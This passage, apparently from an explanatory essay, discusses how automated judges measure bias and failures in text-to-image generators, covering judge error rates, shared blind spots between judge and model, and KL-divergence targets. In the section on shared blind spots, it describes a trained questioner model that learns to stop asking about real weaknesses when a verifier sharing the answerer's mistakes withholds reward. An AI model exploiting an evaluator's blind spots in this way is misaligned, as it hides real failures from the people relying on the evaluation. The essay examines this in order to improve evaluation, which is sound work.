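Random mistakes by the judge make a skew look smaller. If 90 of 100 chefs are men and the judge gets the gender wrong in 10% of pictures, it will count about 82 men, and the measured severity falls from 0.53 to 0.32. Chinchure and colleagues simulated random mistakes at their judge's estimated error rate of 18%, and their bias scores changed by about 13%. As with attribute labels, mistakes that follow a pattern, such as reading short hair as male, can also create a skew that isn't there.

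A judge that labels one generator's pictures accurately may be less accurate on another's. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) found that Gemini-3.5-Flash labelled bias correctly in 92.7% of pictures from open models but only 69.5% of those from proprietary models. Open models probably produced more neutral pictures, which are easy to label. Because of this gap in accuracy, the study relied on human labels for its main results.

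### When the judge and the model share a blind spot

A judge trained like the model under test may make the same mistakes. The system with the trained questioner used Qwen models as the questioner, answering model and verifier during training. If the answering model and the verifier both misjudge which way a person is facing, the verifier accepts the wrong answer and the questioner gets no reward. The questioner would then learn to stop asking about a real weakness. Gemini scored only the final questions, so its scoring couldn't recover those the questioner had learned to avoid.

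AuditDM has a similar limit. It looks for cases where models disagree, so it can miss mistakes they share. Such mistakes may be common. Tong and colleagues gave DALL-E 3, which uses a different text encoder, prompts that had made CLIP-based generators fail, and 69.3% still caused failures. They suggest that the encoders' training data may share gaps.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (November 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It compares one picture from a specially trained version of FLUX.1-dev with the best of several from the original, as picked by a vision-language model. The picked pictures scored 9.2 points lower than the trained version's under a judge based on object detectors, but 0.3 points higher under a vision-language judge. Human checks on another generator showed that the vision-language judge accepted many wrong choices made by the model that picked the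 pictures.

Detector-based judges were also unreliable for some kinds of prompt, such as those involving colours. I would use judges from different families and have people label a sample of the pictures on which the judges disagree. People should also check some pictures on which the judges agree, because a mistake that all the judges share would otherwise stay hidden.

### A skew needs a standard

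OpenBias treats an even split as unbiased, but this is a choice. Someone else might want pictures of chefs to match the profession as it is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can measure the distance from any chosen target:

D = Σ p log₂(p/q)

where p is the share of pictures with each answer and q is the target share. If 80% of the pictures show men, D is 0.28 for a target of 50% and only 0.01 for a target of 75%. The same pictures are clearly skewed by one standard and almost exactly right by the other. For two answers, OpenBias's severity is simply D with an even target.

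An even split makes little sense for many attributes. The biases Kim and colleagues found include gender and hard hats on construction workers, but a user who asks for a construction worker may well expect a hard hat. Chinchure and colleagues separate social biases from incidental correlations, such as programmers who wear glasses, but measure both because incidental correlations also make pictures less varied. Kim and colleagues say people still need to review the results because bias is subjective.

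Failures are easier to call faults than biases are, because the output can be checked against the prompt. If a user asks for an oval cake and gets a round one, the image is wrong, and we can say so without deciding how common oval cakes should be.

A standard for one attribute can also affect others. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues point out in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* that correcting ethnicity or age can make a gender skew better or worse. A developer who balances one attribute should therefore set targets for the others and measure them all again.
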